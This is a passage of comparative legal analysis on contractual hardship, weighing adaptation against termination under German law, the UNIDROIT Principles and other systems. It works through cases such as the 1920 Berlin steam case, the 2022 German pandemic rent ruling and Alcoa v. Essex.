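Schwenzer and Muñoz object to adaptation by a court for similar reasons: it takes the solution away from the people best placed to find it, and it comes too late. In the mostly wealthy countries of the OECD, a civil case takes about 238 days at first instance and an average of 788 days if it goes through the appeals. Elsewhere it can take up to seven years. They put the average arbitration at 13 months, although the three arbitral institutions whose figures they cite averaged between 13.5 and 16 months. Provisional orders are unlikely to help, because a tribunal that temporarily adapted the price would seem to have prejudged the case.

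They add that an imposed adaptation does not end the quarrel. They quote Lord Hoffmann, who said in a 1997 English case that courts should not order a company to keep running a business because such an order "yokes the parties together in a continuing hostile relationship". Parties that want outside help can provide for it in the contract, for example by requiring mediation before arbitration, naming an expert to revise the terms, or fixing a sum that a party must pay if it walks out of the talks in bad faith.

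### How well the argument holds up

The figure of 150 depends on the odds that a court will grant relief. If a judge is as likely to accept the hardship plea as to reject it, each party can expect to lose 50 by going to court, and splitting the difference makes sense. But Schwenzer and Muñoz themselves report that most courts have refused relief even after prices more than doubled. If the chance of relief is one in ten, the buyer's expected loss is only 10, so, leaving legal costs aside, it has little reason to pay more than about 110.

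The duty to limit losses might push the buyer towards a higher price. But for this to work, a judge has to decide afterwards whether the buyer should reasonably have accepted 150. That is very close to adapting the price, which Schwenzer and Muñoz do not want judges to do. Yesim Atamer, another commentator on the convention, doubts that the duty would have this effect at all and expects buyers to reject the offer and sue. Schwenzer and Muñoz reply that legal costs and uncertainty would deter many buyers from suing, especially in long-term contracts. They also cite a Dutch court, which held in 2008 that a seller should have agreed to the buyer's request to change the delivery terms.

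A more serious difficulty is that the example works only if the seller can stop delivering, because the threat to withhold the goods puts the buyer's price of 100 at risk. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, the seller must keep delivering at 100 while it asks for more, so the buyer loses nothing by ignoring the request unless a judge can later change the price. The duty to keep performing should therefore come with the right to ask a court for an adaptation, because without that right the disadvantaged party would have no bargaining power.

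Delay is a real drawback, but it affects the alternatives too. A seller that refuses to deliver and pleads hardship must also wait for a judge to decide whether it owes damages. Termination by simple notice, which Schwenzer and Muñoz prefer to termination by a court, avoids the wait but does not help a party that wants to keep the contract. When the dispute is about a price, a court that adapts the contract late can still put things right with a payment, as the Antwerp court did for the steel seller. This works less well for promises whose breach money cannot easily repair.

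Other scholars defend the duty on practical grounds. Kovač (2020), in *Duty to renegotiate in international commercial law and uncontemplated behavioural effects*, reports that much of the recent European literature expects it to save costs. Rodrigo Uribe wants courts to encourage renegotiation, and Larry DiMatteo values it for preventing waste when long-distance sales or long-term supply contracts run into trouble. Hector MacQueen thinks the duty is of little use to consumers, who can hardly negotiate with a large supplier. Kovač himself is wary of it, and uses game theory and behavioural economics to argue that it may affect parties' behaviour in ways its drafters did not anticipate.

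### Recognising a tactical request

One such effect is opportunism. A party that expects to renegotiate can win a contract by promising too much, then ask for better terms once the other side has no easy alternative.

The best-known evidence comes from infrastructure concessions, in which a government lets a private company run a water system, road or port for a long period. *Granting and Renegotiating Infrastructure Concessions* (World Bank, 2004), by the economist J. Luis Guasch, covers about 1,000 concessions granted in Latin America and the Caribbean between the mid-1980s and 2000. The parties renegotiated roughly 30 per cent of all the concessions and about three-quarters of the water concessions. Companies requested around three-fifths of the renegotiations and governments about a quarter. On average, renegotiation came little more than two years after the award.

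Guasch saw such early and frequent renegotiation as a sign that many companies had bid low and counted on improving the terms later. The figures are consistent with this but do not prove it. Several countries in the region had currency crises in those years, and a sudden devaluation soon after signing is what happened to the builder in UNIDROIT's example. The study also counted renegotiations in general, and no court had tested whether the companies were in hardship. The study is better evidence that early requests deserve scrutiny than that most of them are dishonest.

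The guidance from UNIDROIT and Trans-Lex, together with the experience of the concessions, suggests several signs that a request is tactical:

- The party gives no specific grounds, or will not share the figures behind them.
- It asks very soon after winning the contract, over a change that is small or that it could have expected.
- It waits until the other party is under pressure, although it has known about the change for a long time.
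- It stops performing, or takes steps that would be hard to reverse, before the talks are over.
- It makes no concrete proposal, or makes one and demands an immediate answer.
- Its proposal would leave it better off than the original contract did, or would alter terms that the change did not affect.

No single sign shows whether a request is honest. A late request may be innocent if costs rose slowly, and a party may be unable to make a detailed proposal until the other side supplies information. The metal seller in the Hamburg case asked for more money only eight days after signing, which looks opportunistic, but its own supplier had raised the price. Conduct during the talks usually reveals more than timing. A party that shares its accounts, keeps performing and asks for no more than its added costs has little to gain from inventing a hardship.

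## Deciding whether to adapt the promise or end it

Once the talks have failed and a judge or arbitrator has found hardship, they must decide whether to adapt the contract or end it. German judges must consider adaptation before they allow a party to end the contract. Judges and arbitrators who apply the UNIDROIT Principles may choose either remedy, although everything that happens before the case reaches them favours adaptation.

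### The German ranking

Section 313(1) of the BGB entitles the disadvantaged party only to adaptation. Section 313(3) allows that party to end the contract only if adaptation is impossible or one of the parties cannot reasonably be expected to accept it. That party need not be the disadvantaged one. For example, if a seller could be rescued only by a price that no buyer could fairly be made to pay, the seller may end the contract but cannot demand that price.

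The disadvantaged party normally ends the contract by withdrawal, which unwinds it from the start, so each side returns what it has received. Unwinding a continuing contract, such as a lease, would undo years of performance, so the party may only terminate it for the future. National Law Review's 2025 guide still described the order of remedies this way.

Under German law, Rösler explains, the old contract stands until the disadvantaged party sues for performance on adapted terms, raises hardship as a defence, or declares that it is ending the contract. A party can end the contract by its own declaration even though German law treats ending as a last resort. Under the UNIDROIT Principles, only a court or tribunal can end it. A party that makes its declaration too early may lose if a judge later finds that the contract could have been adapted. The town in the 2011 land exchange case avoided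 this result only because the landowner never made that argument.

Section 313 puts adaptation ahead of termination more firmly than the earlier case law did. In the steam case of 1920, the judges would adapt a contract only if both parties wanted to continue, and Perillo (1998), in *Force Majeure and Hardship under the UNIDROIT Principles of International Commercial Contracts*, still described German law that way. Section 313 has no such condition, so a party that would rather end the contract can be held to an adapted version if that party can reasonably be expected to accept it.

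In the older cases, the disadvantaged party could also terminate if the other side refused an amendment. Section 313(3) does not mention refusal. Lutzi reads the 2011 judgment as restoring the right to terminate after a refusal to renegotiate, but the judges allowed this only as a narrow exception.

### The open choice in the UNIDROIT Principles

Under Article 6.2.3(4), a court that finds hardship "may, if reasonable," terminate the contract at a date and on terms that it fixes, or adapt the contract to restore its equilibrium. The article lists termination first and does not make either remedy depend on the failure of the other.

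The words "if reasonable" apply to both remedies, so a judge may find hardship and still grant neither. In its comments, UNIDROIT says the judge may instead confirm the contract as it stands or direct the parties to resume their talks.

A judge who ends a contract for hardship has to set the terms on which it ends, because the ordinary rules on termination are meant for cases in which one party has failed to perform. The consequences of those rules for work already done might not suit a case in which neither party has broken the contract.

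Any preference for adaptation comes from the earlier steps. The disadvantaged party has to request renegotiation before it can go to court, and the purpose of those talks is to adapt the original terms.

Scholars disagree about how far this binds the judge. Rösler wrote in 2007 that the UNIDROIT Principles and the Principles of European Contract Law give neither remedy priority. In 2012, Rösler regretted that the model rules do not say that adaptation comes first, but thought this would normally follow from the general principle of maintaining contracts. Lutzi goes further and describes the model rules as giving priority to adaptation, citing commentaries on them, including one by McKendrick on the UNIDROIT Principles.

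The 2007 reading best fits the text of Article 6.2.3(4). A German judge misapplies section 313 by allowing a party to withdraw when a reasonable adaptation was available, but an arbitrator who terminates the contract in the same situation under the Principles is wrong only if termination was unreasonable.

### The beer contract

In UNIDROIT's example of the beer importer, the exporter admits that the ban on alcohol is hardship, so the judge only has to decide what should happen to the third year of the contract.

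The choice between adapting the contract and ending it depends on whether the importer can sell the beer in a neighbouring country. If it can, but only at a substantially lower price, the judge may uphold the contract and reduce what the importer pays, because the deliveries are still useful and the reduction can correct the imbalance.

If the importer has no other market, a lower price would not help, because the importer still could not sell the beer. The judge may then terminate the contract, but should require the importer to pay for the last consignment, which is already on its way, because the exporter sent it while the contract was in force. A judge can attach such a term to a termination, and it stops the importer from passing the whole cost of the ban on to the exporter.

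A German judge would probably reach the same results. The importer may not terminate if adaptation is possible, and a useful adaptation requires a nearby market.

UNIDROIT does not mention what the exporter could do with the beer. Suppose it could sell the third year's supply to someone else at the full price. The exporter would then lose almost nothing from termination. If the contract continued at a lower price, the exporter would lose money and the importer would be sending the beer to a poor market for no good reason. Termination would be the better remedy even though the beer still had some value to the importer. Both texts allow this argument, since the remedy under section 313(3) depends partly on what either party can reasonably be expected to accept, and Article 6.2.3(4) requires the remedy to be reasonable. So a judge should consider whether the promise is still useful and how well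 each party could manage without it.

### How other legal systems choose

Other rules on changed circumstances range from allowing only adaptation to allowing only termination. The table compares the two main texts with the European model rules, the civil codes of France, Belgium, China, the Netherlands and Italy, two model clauses from the International Chamber of Commerce (ICC), and English and American law.

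| Rule | Must the parties try to renegotiate first? | Remedies | Which comes first? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Germany, section 313 BGB | No, but ignoring a justified request can lead to damages | Adaptation, withdrawal or termination | Adaptation |
| UNIDROIT Principles, Article 6.2.3 | Yes | Termination, adaptation, further talks or the old terms | Neither |
| Principles of European Contract Law, Article 6:111 | Yes | Termination or adaptation | Neither |
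| Draft Common Frame of Reference, Article III.–1:110 | Yes, the disadvantaged party must try | Adaptation or termination | Neither |
| France, Article 1195 | Yes | Adaptation or termination at either party's request | Neither |
| Belgium, Article 5.74 (in force since 2023) | Yes | Adaptation or full or partial termination | Neither |
| China, Article 533 (in force since 2021) | Yes | Adaptation or termination, according to fairness | Neither |
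| Netherlands, Article 6:258 | No | Adaptation or full or partial termination, with retroactive effect if the judge wishes | Neither |
| Italy, Article 1467 | No | Termination, unless the other party offers fair terms | Termination |
| Italy, Article 1468 (only one party has obligations) | No | A smaller obligation or a different way of performing it | Adaptation |
| ICC hardship clause, 2003 | Yes | Termination by the disadvantaged party | Termination |
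| ICC hardship clause, 2020 | Yes | The parties choose in advance between termination by a party, termination by a judge, and a judge's power to adapt or terminate | The parties decide |
| England, frustration | No | The contract ends automatically | Termination |
| United States, impracticability and frustration | No | Release from the contract | Termination |

Unlike German law, most codes and model rules that allow adaptation let the judge choose between adapting the contract and ending it. In 2023, China's Supreme People's Court narrowed that choice by telling judges not to end a contract when the parties have asked only to adapt it. If one party asks for adaptation and the other for termination, the judge still decides according to fairness.

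The French government's 2015 draft of Article 1195 would have let either party ask a judge to end the contract, but the judge could have adapted it only if both parties agreed. According to Lutzi, practitioners complained that this gave judges too much power, while academics complained that it did not go far enough. The final 2016 version lets either party ask for either remedy but, unlike section 313, does not rank them.

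In Italy, a party whose performance has become excessively onerous can ask only for termination, and the other party can save the contract by offering to change the terms fairly. Lutzi and Perillo group this rule with the Dutch one, but Rösler notes more precisely that Italian judges generally cannot adapt a contract. They decide whether an offer is fair and do not have to write one. But a party that wants to keep its contract has to ask a court to end it and hope that the other side makes an offer.

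Article 1468 is a better model for a one-sided promise. When only one party has obligations, that party may ask to perform less, or in a different way, to the extent needed to make the burden fair. The article does not mention termination, presumably because the promisee has no obligations to be released from.

The ICC clauses suggest that international traders have been less keen on adaptation by judges than many European scholars have been. The ICC's 2003 model clause required the parties to negotiate and let the disadvantaged party terminate if the talks failed. The ICC offered adaptation by a judge or arbitrator only in 2020, as one of three options.

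American courts release a party when an unexpected event makes performance impracticable or pointless. Perillo writes that the United States "flirts with" a vague doctrine of impracticability. In *ALCOA v. Essex* (1980), a federal judge in Pennsylvania rewrote the price in a long-term aluminium contract, but other American judges have rarely followed that example.

### What ending a contract does to the loss

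The English case *Staffordshire Area Health Authority v South Staffordshire Waterworks Co* (1978) shows why the choice matters. A waterworks company had promised to supply a hospital with water "at all times hereafter" at fixed prices. Decades later, when other customers were paying about 19 times as much, the company gave six months' notice that it was ending the agreement. The Court of Appeal held that the notice was valid.

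Two of the three judges reached this result by interpreting the agreement as having no fixed duration, so that either party could end it on reasonable notice. Lord Denning also relied on the radical change in circumstances. Perillo points out that the majority's approach would not work for a contract with a fixed term.

The facts closely resemble those of the Canal de Craponne case, where the French judges kept the old charges and the supplier bore the entire loss from centuries of rising prices. The English hospital instead lost all the protection of its fixed price. A judge with the power to adapt the promise could have raised the price of the water and preserved the hospital's right to better terms than other customers had.

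The same thing happens in an ordinary sale, such as the earlier example of goods promised for 100 that come to cost 200. If a judge enforces the contract, the seller bears the whole increase, and if the judge ends it, the buyer does. Termination therefore moves the loss from the seller to the buyer, though it can look neutral because the judge writes no new terms. A judge can soften this through the terms of the termination, for example by ordering a payment, but only adaptation lets the parties share the loss and continue the contract.

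### Other reasons for putting adaptation first

Lutzi explains that German judges also preferred adaptation because they justified relief by the principle of good faith. If a buyer acts in bad faith by insisting on one outdated term, a judge can remove the unfairness by changing that term. The buyer has done nothing to lose the rest of the contract. Doctrines that began with impossibility, like English frustration, more naturally lead to ending the contract, because nobody can adapt a duty to deliver something that no longer exists.

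Rösler argues that adaptation stays faithful to the contract. He also argues, on grounds of proportionality, that a judge should end a contract only after establishing that no smaller intervention would work.

Adaptation also protects people outside the contract, such as the gas customers in Bordeaux, who would have lost their supply if the company had gone bankrupt. They could not have renegotiated the contract themselves.

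Ending a contract over a temporary disturbance usually does far more harm than the disturbance itself. Shops that had to close during the COVID-19 pandemic wanted relief from rent for some weeks or months, and many would have been worse off without their premises. *Die Störung der Geschäftsgrundlage im Gewerbemietrecht und die COVID-19-Pandemie* (2020), a survey by the German parliament's research service, describes how lawyers disagreed about whether section 313 could provide that relief. Kumkar and Voß thought it could oblige landlords to adapt their leases. Weidt and Schiewek replied that a commercial tenant normally bears the risk of being unable to use the premises, so section 313 would apply only under very narrow conditions. In July 2020 a court in Heidelberg refused relief to a tenant that had not shown a threat to its survival or comparable economic damage. But the Bundesgerichtshof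 held in January 2022 that a tenant need not prove its survival was at risk.

### Objections to the ranking

Horn objects that adapting a contract is not a judge's job. Trans-Lex's *Principle VIII.2* (2016) describes the problem for arbitrators. A tribunal normally decides a legal dispute by answering yes or no, but a contract can be revised in many ways, and choosing one is "a commercial, rather than a legal decision." Trans-Lex therefore allows a tribunal to adapt a contract only if the applicable procedural law authorizes it to. That law usually does if the parties have included a hardship clause.

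As Horn recognised, the objection is much weaker for a price than for open-ended terms. Judges already estimate market prices when they award damages, so they should be able to estimate one to adapt a contract. For other terms, much depends on how far the original agreement can guide the judge. A judge with a good method for working out the adaptation is closer to interpreting the contract than to planning the parties' business.

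Opponents also fear uncertainty. Lutzi answers that German judges have kept to the narrow limits of the older case law since 2002, although parties seem to plead section 313 more and more often. Most German and foreign commentators do not think section 313 has undermined legal certainty, though some, including Zweigert and Kötz in their comparative law textbook, disagree. Uncertainty is mainly an objection to having a hardship doctrine at all, because once a judge has found hardship, ending the contract upsets the parties' plans at least as much as changing one of its terms.

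Rösler supports the doctrine but calls hardship "a dangerous instrument" if judges define it too broadly, and notes that the doctrine was open to abuse in Nazi Germany. Courts that can rewrite private agreements can do so for a government's purposes as easily as for the parties'. This is a good reason to keep the threshold for hardship high and any adaptation close to the original bargain.

Lutzi defends the first French draft with a different argument, that the threat of termination produces better agreements. Commercial parties often want to keep their contract and control its terms, so the prospect of losing the contract could encourage them to settle. Schwenzer and Muñoz also prefer to leave new terms to the parties, because of the delay and hostility discussed earlier.

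The threat of termination works well only if both parties would suffer if the contract ended. In the example of goods that have doubled in price, the seller would be glad to lose the contract and has no reason to accept less than 200. The Berlin landlord would have been in a similar position. When one party would profit from termination, the threat gives that party most of the bargaining power. Ranking adaptation first takes much of that power away, because the party cannot count on being released if it rejects a fair compromise.

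### When ending the promise is right

The case for ending a promise is clearest when the promise has lost its purpose. In the German match-fixing case, one football club bought a player from another before it emerged that he had taken part in the scandal. The judges' decisive argument was that the player had become useless to both clubs. A lower transfer fee would still have left the buyer with a player it could not use. The importer with nowhere to sell its beer is in much the same position.

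A promise is also harder to adapt to a permanent change than to a temporary one. French administrative judges grant extra payment to help a supplier through a difficult period, but if the obstacle turns out to be permanent, they treat the case as force majeure and the contract ends. They established this rule in 1932, in a case about the Cherbourg tramways. The reasoning suits a public service that needs a subsidy to survive, because otherwise the public would have to support a failing arrangement forever. It suits a price less well, because if the cost of coal has risen for good, a new price can be permanent too.

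Sometimes adaptation is possible but would burden the other party too much. Rösler's example is the sale of the share in the spinning mill. Money lost 80 per cent of its purchasing power between the agreement in May 1919 and the beginning of 1920, so the buyer would have had to pay five times as many marks to give the seller the same value. Rösler thinks a judge today would hardly consider this reasonable for the buyer and would let the seller withdraw.

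That conclusion is open to doubt, because five times as many marks would have been worth about the same as the original price, and a share in a mill should hold its value better than money does. The increase would have been unfair mainly to a buyer whose income and savings had shrunk with the currency. The Reichsgericht avoided guessing by leaving the choice to the buyer, who knew better than a judge whether the mill was still worth the price.

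Perillo's test helps separate these cases, although it addresses when judges should grant relief, not which remedy they should choose. He argues that relief is most justified in two situations. In the first, an unexpected event causes a loss to one party and a windfall to the other. Adaptation is the natural remedy there because the judge can use the windfall to cover part of the loss. In the second, release would save one party from an unexpected loss and leave the other no worse off than if the parties had never made a contract. Termination does little harm in that situation, but it does much more when the promisee has given something up in reliance on the promise and cannot get it back.

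A judge may also have good reason to leave the contract as it is. During the oil crisis of 1973, an importer refused to go on supplying a German city at the agreed price. In 1978 the Bundesgerichtshof rejected the importer's claim for relief. The price was fixed, the importer had failed to build up reserves when it saw the crisis coming, and the contract had only two and a half months left to run. The first two facts concern the test for hardship, but the third also affects the choice of remedy. When a contract is about to expire, one party can often absorb the remaining loss more easily than both can bear the cost of renegotiating.

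Sending the parties back to negotiate makes sense when they have not yet really negotiated, perhaps because one of them withheld its figures or ignored a request to talk. It is much less useful after long and serious talks, since the parties have already shown that they cannot agree. If the promise still has value then and a judge can identify fair terms, the judge should adapt it for the disadvantaged party.

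## Working out the adaptation closest to the original bargain

The idea of an adaptation "closest to the original" follows from the limits that section 313 of the BGB and the UNIDROIT Principles each set on adaptation, though neither text uses those words.

In the translation Rösler quotes, section 313(1) entitles a party to adaptation "insofar as" nobody could reasonably expect it to keep to the unchanged contract. This wording limits both whether a judge may change the contract and by how much. A supplier that could reasonably manage on a price of 130 therefore has no right to 150.

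Article 6.2.3(4)(b) of the Principles allows a judge to adapt a contract "with a view to restoring its equilibrium". A judge can only restore a balance that once existed, so the judge measures the adaptation against the exchange the parties made, including any advantage that one of them had bargained for. If the Berlin tenant had negotiated a good price for its steam in 1912, the adapted price should still have favoured the tenant.

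Read literally, the two texts could lead to different results. A German judge would stop adjusting the terms once they became bearable, which might leave the disadvantaged party with a considerable loss, while fully restoring the old equilibrium would leave it with none. UNIDROIT's comment on the article narrows this difference. Under the comment, the judge should seek "a fair distribution of the losses between the parties", and a new price need not cover the whole loss. How much it covers depends partly on how far one party had taken the risk and how far the party receiving the performance can still benefit from it.

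### What the judge is trying to restore

A judge who wants to stay close to the original bargain could aim for the terms the parties would have agreed to if they had foreseen the change, the balance of gain and loss they started with, or a fair split of the unexpected loss. In *Aluminum Co. of America v. Essex Group, Inc.* (1980), the United States District Court for the Western District of Pennsylvania attached a survey of foreign law covering all three. Swiss judges had supplied the missing term that the parties would have chosen. Argentina's government lawyers wanted to preserve the "economic and financial equation" of public contracts. German judges had shown some tendency to divide the effects evenly.

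The hypothetical agreement is arguably the most faithful to the parties. It is also the natural next step under section 313(1), since the judge has already had to decide that they would have made a different contract or none. But it is hard to establish, and it depends on what the parties are assumed to have known. If they had known for certain that costs would more than double, the supplier would have charged far more, and the buyer might have gone elsewhere. If they had known only that this was possible, they would probably have kept their price and added a clause. The second assumption is more useful, because people who make contracts plan for possibilities, and because the first will often produce no contract at all.

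Even then, the answer depends on which party had more bargaining power. A buyer with ten suppliers to choose from might have insisted that the supplier bear all the risk.

The original balance of gain and loss is easier to calculate, because the parties usually have figures for what they expected to spend and earn. But restoring it puts the entire unexpected loss on the other party, who did not cause it either. A fair split avoids this but has the least basis in what the parties agreed, since nothing in an ordinary contract of sale suggests that they meant to share such a loss.

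### One contract, three prices

Suppose a supplier promises goods for 100 and expects them to cost 80. The cost turns out to be 180, so at the agreed price the supplier loses 80 instead of earning 20.

| Method | New price | Supplier's result | Extra cost to the buyer |
|---|---|---|---|
| No adaptation | 100 | Loss of 80 | 0 |
| Full relief | 200 | Profit of 20 | 100 |
| Even split of the increase | 150 | Loss of 30 | 50 |
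| Supplier bears the first 50, and the parties split the rest | 125 | Loss of 55 | 25 |

The judge reaches each adapted price by deciding how much of the increase of 100 was an ordinary risk that the supplier had accepted (R) and what share of the remainder the buyer should pay (S). The new price is then 100 + S × (100 − R). With full relief, R is zero and S is one. With an even split, R is zero and S is a half. In the last row, R is 50 and S is a half.

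Full relief is the most obvious way to restore the old balance, but the price it requires depends on why the supplier's costs rose. The supplier expected a profit of 20, which was also a quarter of its costs. A judge could preserve the amount by setting the price at 200, or the proportion by setting it at 225, for a profit of 45. If only the supplier's own materials have become more expensive, a price of 225 leaves the supplier better off than the contract promised. If money has lost its value and all prices have risen at the same rate, 45 now buys what 20 used to buy, and a price of 200 would give the supplier too little.

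The strongest reason for deducting ordinary risk first is that a fixed price always puts some risk on the supplier, and an adaptation that ignores this gives the supplier something it never bargained for. Skipping the deduction also produces odd results near the threshold for relief. Suppose a judge grants relief only when costs rise by more than 50, and two suppliers each expected a profit of 20. The first supplier's costs rise by 49, so it gets no relief and loses 29. The second supplier's costs rise by 51. It loses only 5.50 if the increase is split evenly, and it earns its full 20 if relief is complete. The supplier with the smaller cost increase therefore ends up worse off. If the judge deducts the first 50 and splits the remaining 1 evenly, the second supplier recovers 0.50 and loses 30.50, slightly more than the first.

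Finding R is the hard part. Parties don't write "we accept the first 50" into a contract, so a judge has to infer the figure from price histories, the trade's usual margins and the contract's other clauses.

None of these prices makes sense if the goods are no longer worth that much to the buyer. A buyer who can earn 140 from them would still profit at 125 but lose money at 150. But if the market price has risen to 220, the buyer still saves money at 200. This is presumably why UNIDROIT tells judges to consider what the receiving party can still gain from the performance.

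### The steam case of 1920

The Reichsgericht called for a fair split between the Berlin landlord and tenant but did not say how to calculate it. It left the adjustment to "the experience of the judge and his sensitive appreciation of both sides". It reversed the decision against the landlord without setting a price.

The landlord's figures show how difficult the calculation would have been. It lost 89,000 marks over 23 months, during which the rent came to about 17,900 marks. Full relief would have cost the tenant almost five times its rent on top of what it had already paid. An even split would still have cost 44,500 marks, about two and a half times the rent. The judges had warned against shifting so much of the loss that the tenant's position became "unbearable", and paying even half would have been unbearable for many tenants. A business that used industrial steam may have been able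 to raise its prices during the inflation, but the judgment contains nothing about that.

The judges used the rent control officer's tenfold increase only as a striking illustration of how much conditions had changed. It could not stand in for a calculation, because the old price no longer bound anyone when the officer set the increase. Applying it to the earlier period would have replaced the agreed price with a current one and put most or all of the increase on the tenant.

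The judges also briefly suggested another way to justify the result. They wrote that when changed conditions make a performance impossible, a gap may open in the contract, and the judge must fill it like any other gap. Pursuing this idea would have led them to the hypothetical agreement, and they would have had to ask what a landlord and tenant in 1912 would have written about the price of coal in a long war. They thought that nobody in Germany could have imagined such a war, so they had little to go on. Fairness was the more practical standard, though it gave the lower court almost no guidance.

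### The pandemic rent case of 2022

A century later, judges in Dresden tried the simplest fair split, but the Bundesgerichtshof overturned it in *Urteil XII ZR 8/21* (2022). The case concerned a shop in Saxony that sold textiles and everyday goods. State government orders kept it shut from 19 March to 19 April 2020. The tenant paid none of April's €7,854 rent, and the landlord sued for it.

The trial court awarded all of it. On appeal, the Dresden judges reasoned that neither party had caused or foreseen the pandemic, so each should carry half the burden. They halved the rent for every day of the closure, which brought April's rent down to €5,366.90. The tenant had paid March in full, so it got a credit of €1,646.81 for the closed days in that month and owed €3,720.09. Jasper Rechtsanwalte's *Corona-Related Closure* (2021) reports that in April 2021 the Berlin appeal court also allowed a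 tenant to halve its rent, without having to show that the closure threatened its survival.

Both parties in the Dresden case appealed again. The Bundesgerichtshof accepted most of the reasoning, because a general shutdown goes beyond the risk that a commercial tenant ordinarily bears. The judges also considered the hypothetical agreement and concluded that honest parties who had considered a possible pandemic in 2013 would have provided some way of adapting the rent instead of leaving the whole risk with the tenant.

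They would not necessarily have agreed on half, however. A hypothetical clause of this kind establishes that the rent may change, but not by how much, and the Dresden judges had filled the space with a round number. For the Bundesgerichtshof, a judge must first find out what the closure actually cost this tenant and whether that loss makes the full rent unreasonable. Several things count:

- the fall in turnover at the premises in question, and not across the tenant's whole group of companies
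- what the tenant did, or could have done, to reduce its losses
- state aid and any insurance payments, but not loans, which the tenant has to pay back
- the landlord's interests

The tenant must prove its losses and its efforts to limit them. If it claims to have received no state aid, it must show that it tried to get some, or the judge will treat it as if it had received the aid. A landlord who argues that the losses had another cause must prove that.

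Counting state aid avoids compensating the tenant twice. Suppose the closure cost a shop €6,000 and the state paid it €5,000. Halving its rent of €7,854 would give the shop another €3,927, at the landlord's expense, to cover a remaining loss of €1,000.

The Dresden judges had not decided whether the tenant had received any aid. They had also not asked why a tenant that supposedly could not bear April's rent had been able to pay the rent in full for every later month of 2020. The Bundesgerichtshof sent the case back to them. The judges who hear the evidence decide the amount of any adaptation, and they may estimate it.

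This follows closely from the words "insofar as". An adaptation has to fit the particular party's burden, and a fixed fraction ignores it. But assessing each burden is slow. The landlord and tenant went through three courts over a single month's rent, and the result was an order to gather more evidence. Under a half-rent rule they could have settled in an afternoon. A flat rule would have given too much relief to shops that lost little and not enough to those that lost nearly everything, but that may be tolerable for tens of thousands of small, similar disputes.

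In a second rent case a month later, the Bundesgerichtshof also rejected a compromise under which half would be presumed right unless either party proved otherwise. SKW Schwarz's *Contractual adjustments due to disturbance of the basis of the contract* (2022), a law firm's survey of that year's rulings, reports that the judges would not put the burden of proof on whichever party wanted to depart from half, and that they said a landlord's economic dependence on the rent could matter. A presumption might have been good policy, but it is hard to reconcile with section 313, because the party asking for an adaptation has to show that it needs one.

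### Alcoa v. Essex

The most detailed adaptation of a price comes from the United States. In 1967 the aluminium producer Alcoa agreed to convert alumina that Essex supplied into aluminium at a plant in Warrick, Indiana. The contract ran to the end of 1983, and Essex could extend it by five years. Essex was starting to make aluminium wire and wanted a secure supply at a price that would let it compete with producers like Alcoa.

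The price began at 15 cents a pound. Four cents stayed fixed, and the rest moved with an index of construction costs, wages at the Warrick plant, and an index of wholesale prices for industrial goods. The wholesale index was meant to track Alcoa's non-labour production costs. Alcoa designed the scheme with help from the economist Alan Greenspan, and both companies checked how the indices had behaved in the past. Essex also secured a ceiling of 65 per cent of a published price for aluminium. Alcoa hoped to earn about four cents a pound, but because the index would never match its costs exactly, Alcoa could foresee profits from one cent in a bad year to seven in a good one.

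Electricity was the largest cost the wholesale index was supposed to track. After 1973, higher oil prices and new pollution controls made electricity prices rise much faster than other prices. By 1978 Alcoa's non-labour production costs were 5.7 times their 1967 level, while the wholesale index had only doubled. Alcoa lost about 10.5 cents on every pound that year, or $8.6 million, and stood to lose more than $75 million over the rest of the contract. Essex was reselling some of the metal. In June 1979 it could resell metal that had cost it about 36 cents a pound for about 73 cents.

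Alcoa asked Judge Teitelbaum to replace the wholesale index with its actual costs, or else to release it. He would not end the contract, because Alcoa could then have sold its services in a booming market, and Essex would have lost both its supply and the legitimate benefits of a good bargain. He also gave Alcoa less than its actual costs would have yielded. His order used three prices:

- A, the ceiling already in the contract
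- B1, the contract's indexed price
- B2, the price that would give Alcoa a profit of one cent a pound

Essex had to pay whichever of B1 and B2 was higher, but never more than A. In symbols, the price was min(A, max(B1, B2)).

Suppose, using invented figures, that the indexed price is 25 cents and the ceiling is 36. If Alcoa's costs are 39 cents, B2 is 40, so Essex pays the ceiling of 36 and Alcoa loses 3. If costs fall to 30, Essex pays 31 and Alcoa earns its one cent. If they fall to 20, the indexed price of 25 applies again, and Alcoa earns 5. Alcoa had to recalculate every quarter and then refund or bill the difference.

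The one cent came from the bottom of the range that the parties could have foreseen in 1967. Alcoa therefore kept the risk it had accepted, and Essex took on the excess, up to its own ceiling. The parties had agreed during the trial that the ceiling price would be a suitable remedy if Alcoa won, although Alcoa would still lose money at that price. The judge added the other two prices because a contract fixed at the ceiling might become far too generous to Alcoa if conditions changed.

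In the earlier example, if the supplier expected to earn 20 but could foresee earning only 5 in a bad year, this method would set the price at 185. The supplier bears the first 15 of the increase (R), and the buyer pays the rest (S is one) unless the contract has a ceiling.

Judge Teitelbaum partly explained in a footnote why the buyer should pay all the rest rather than half. Essex's gains matched Alcoa's losses, whereas in the cases about the closing of the Suez Canal, the shipowner's extra costs had not given the other party an equal profit. Whether the other party has a matching gain seems to be the best available guide to setting S. If the buyer has one, the judge can draw on it, as in Perillo's argument for relief. If there is no matching gain, as when a pandemic closes a shop and brings the landlord nothing, somebody has to be worse off, and the case for sharing the loss is stronger.

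He measured only what Alcoa had actually lost and gave no weight to the even larger profits it could have made by selling in the open market. Missing out on a better deal does not in itself upset the equilibrium of the deal a seller made.

### How well the Alcoa remedy holds up

American judges had long repeated that courts do not make contracts for the parties. Judge Teitelbaum replied that legislation already directed courts to supply missing terms when the parties clearly intended to have a contract. He also thought the maxim had less force when a judge was settling a dispute under an existing contract than when creating one. He admitted that the two companies' managers knew their business better than he did and could probably negotiate a better arrangement. But he knew what had happened since 1967, which they had not known when they signed. He also argued that a party that benefits from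 an outdated bargain has little reason to negotiate if no court can intervene.

The reply is fairly convincing in this case because nearly everything in the formula came from the parties. They had written the indexed price and the ceiling, and the one cent came from evidence of their planning. This answers much of Horn's worry about judges who plan other people's business. But few contracts come with such good records, and without a ceiling and a well-studied range of profits, the judge would have had to make up the numbers. Hindsight also couldn't help him with the years the contract still had to run, because he could predict the price of electricity no better than the companies had. He used the quarterly recalculation to get around that problem.

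A more awkward objection is that Essex had bargained for a ceiling but Alcoa had not bargained for a floor, so one could conclude that Alcoa took the risk of any outcome below the ceiling. The judge recognised that a floor would have cured the problem, but found that even people of exceptional foresight would not have seen the need for one in 1967 because the indices had been so steady. That is plausible for a large electricity shock, but a company that hired an eminent economist to design a price formula could be expected to ask what would happen if the formula failed.

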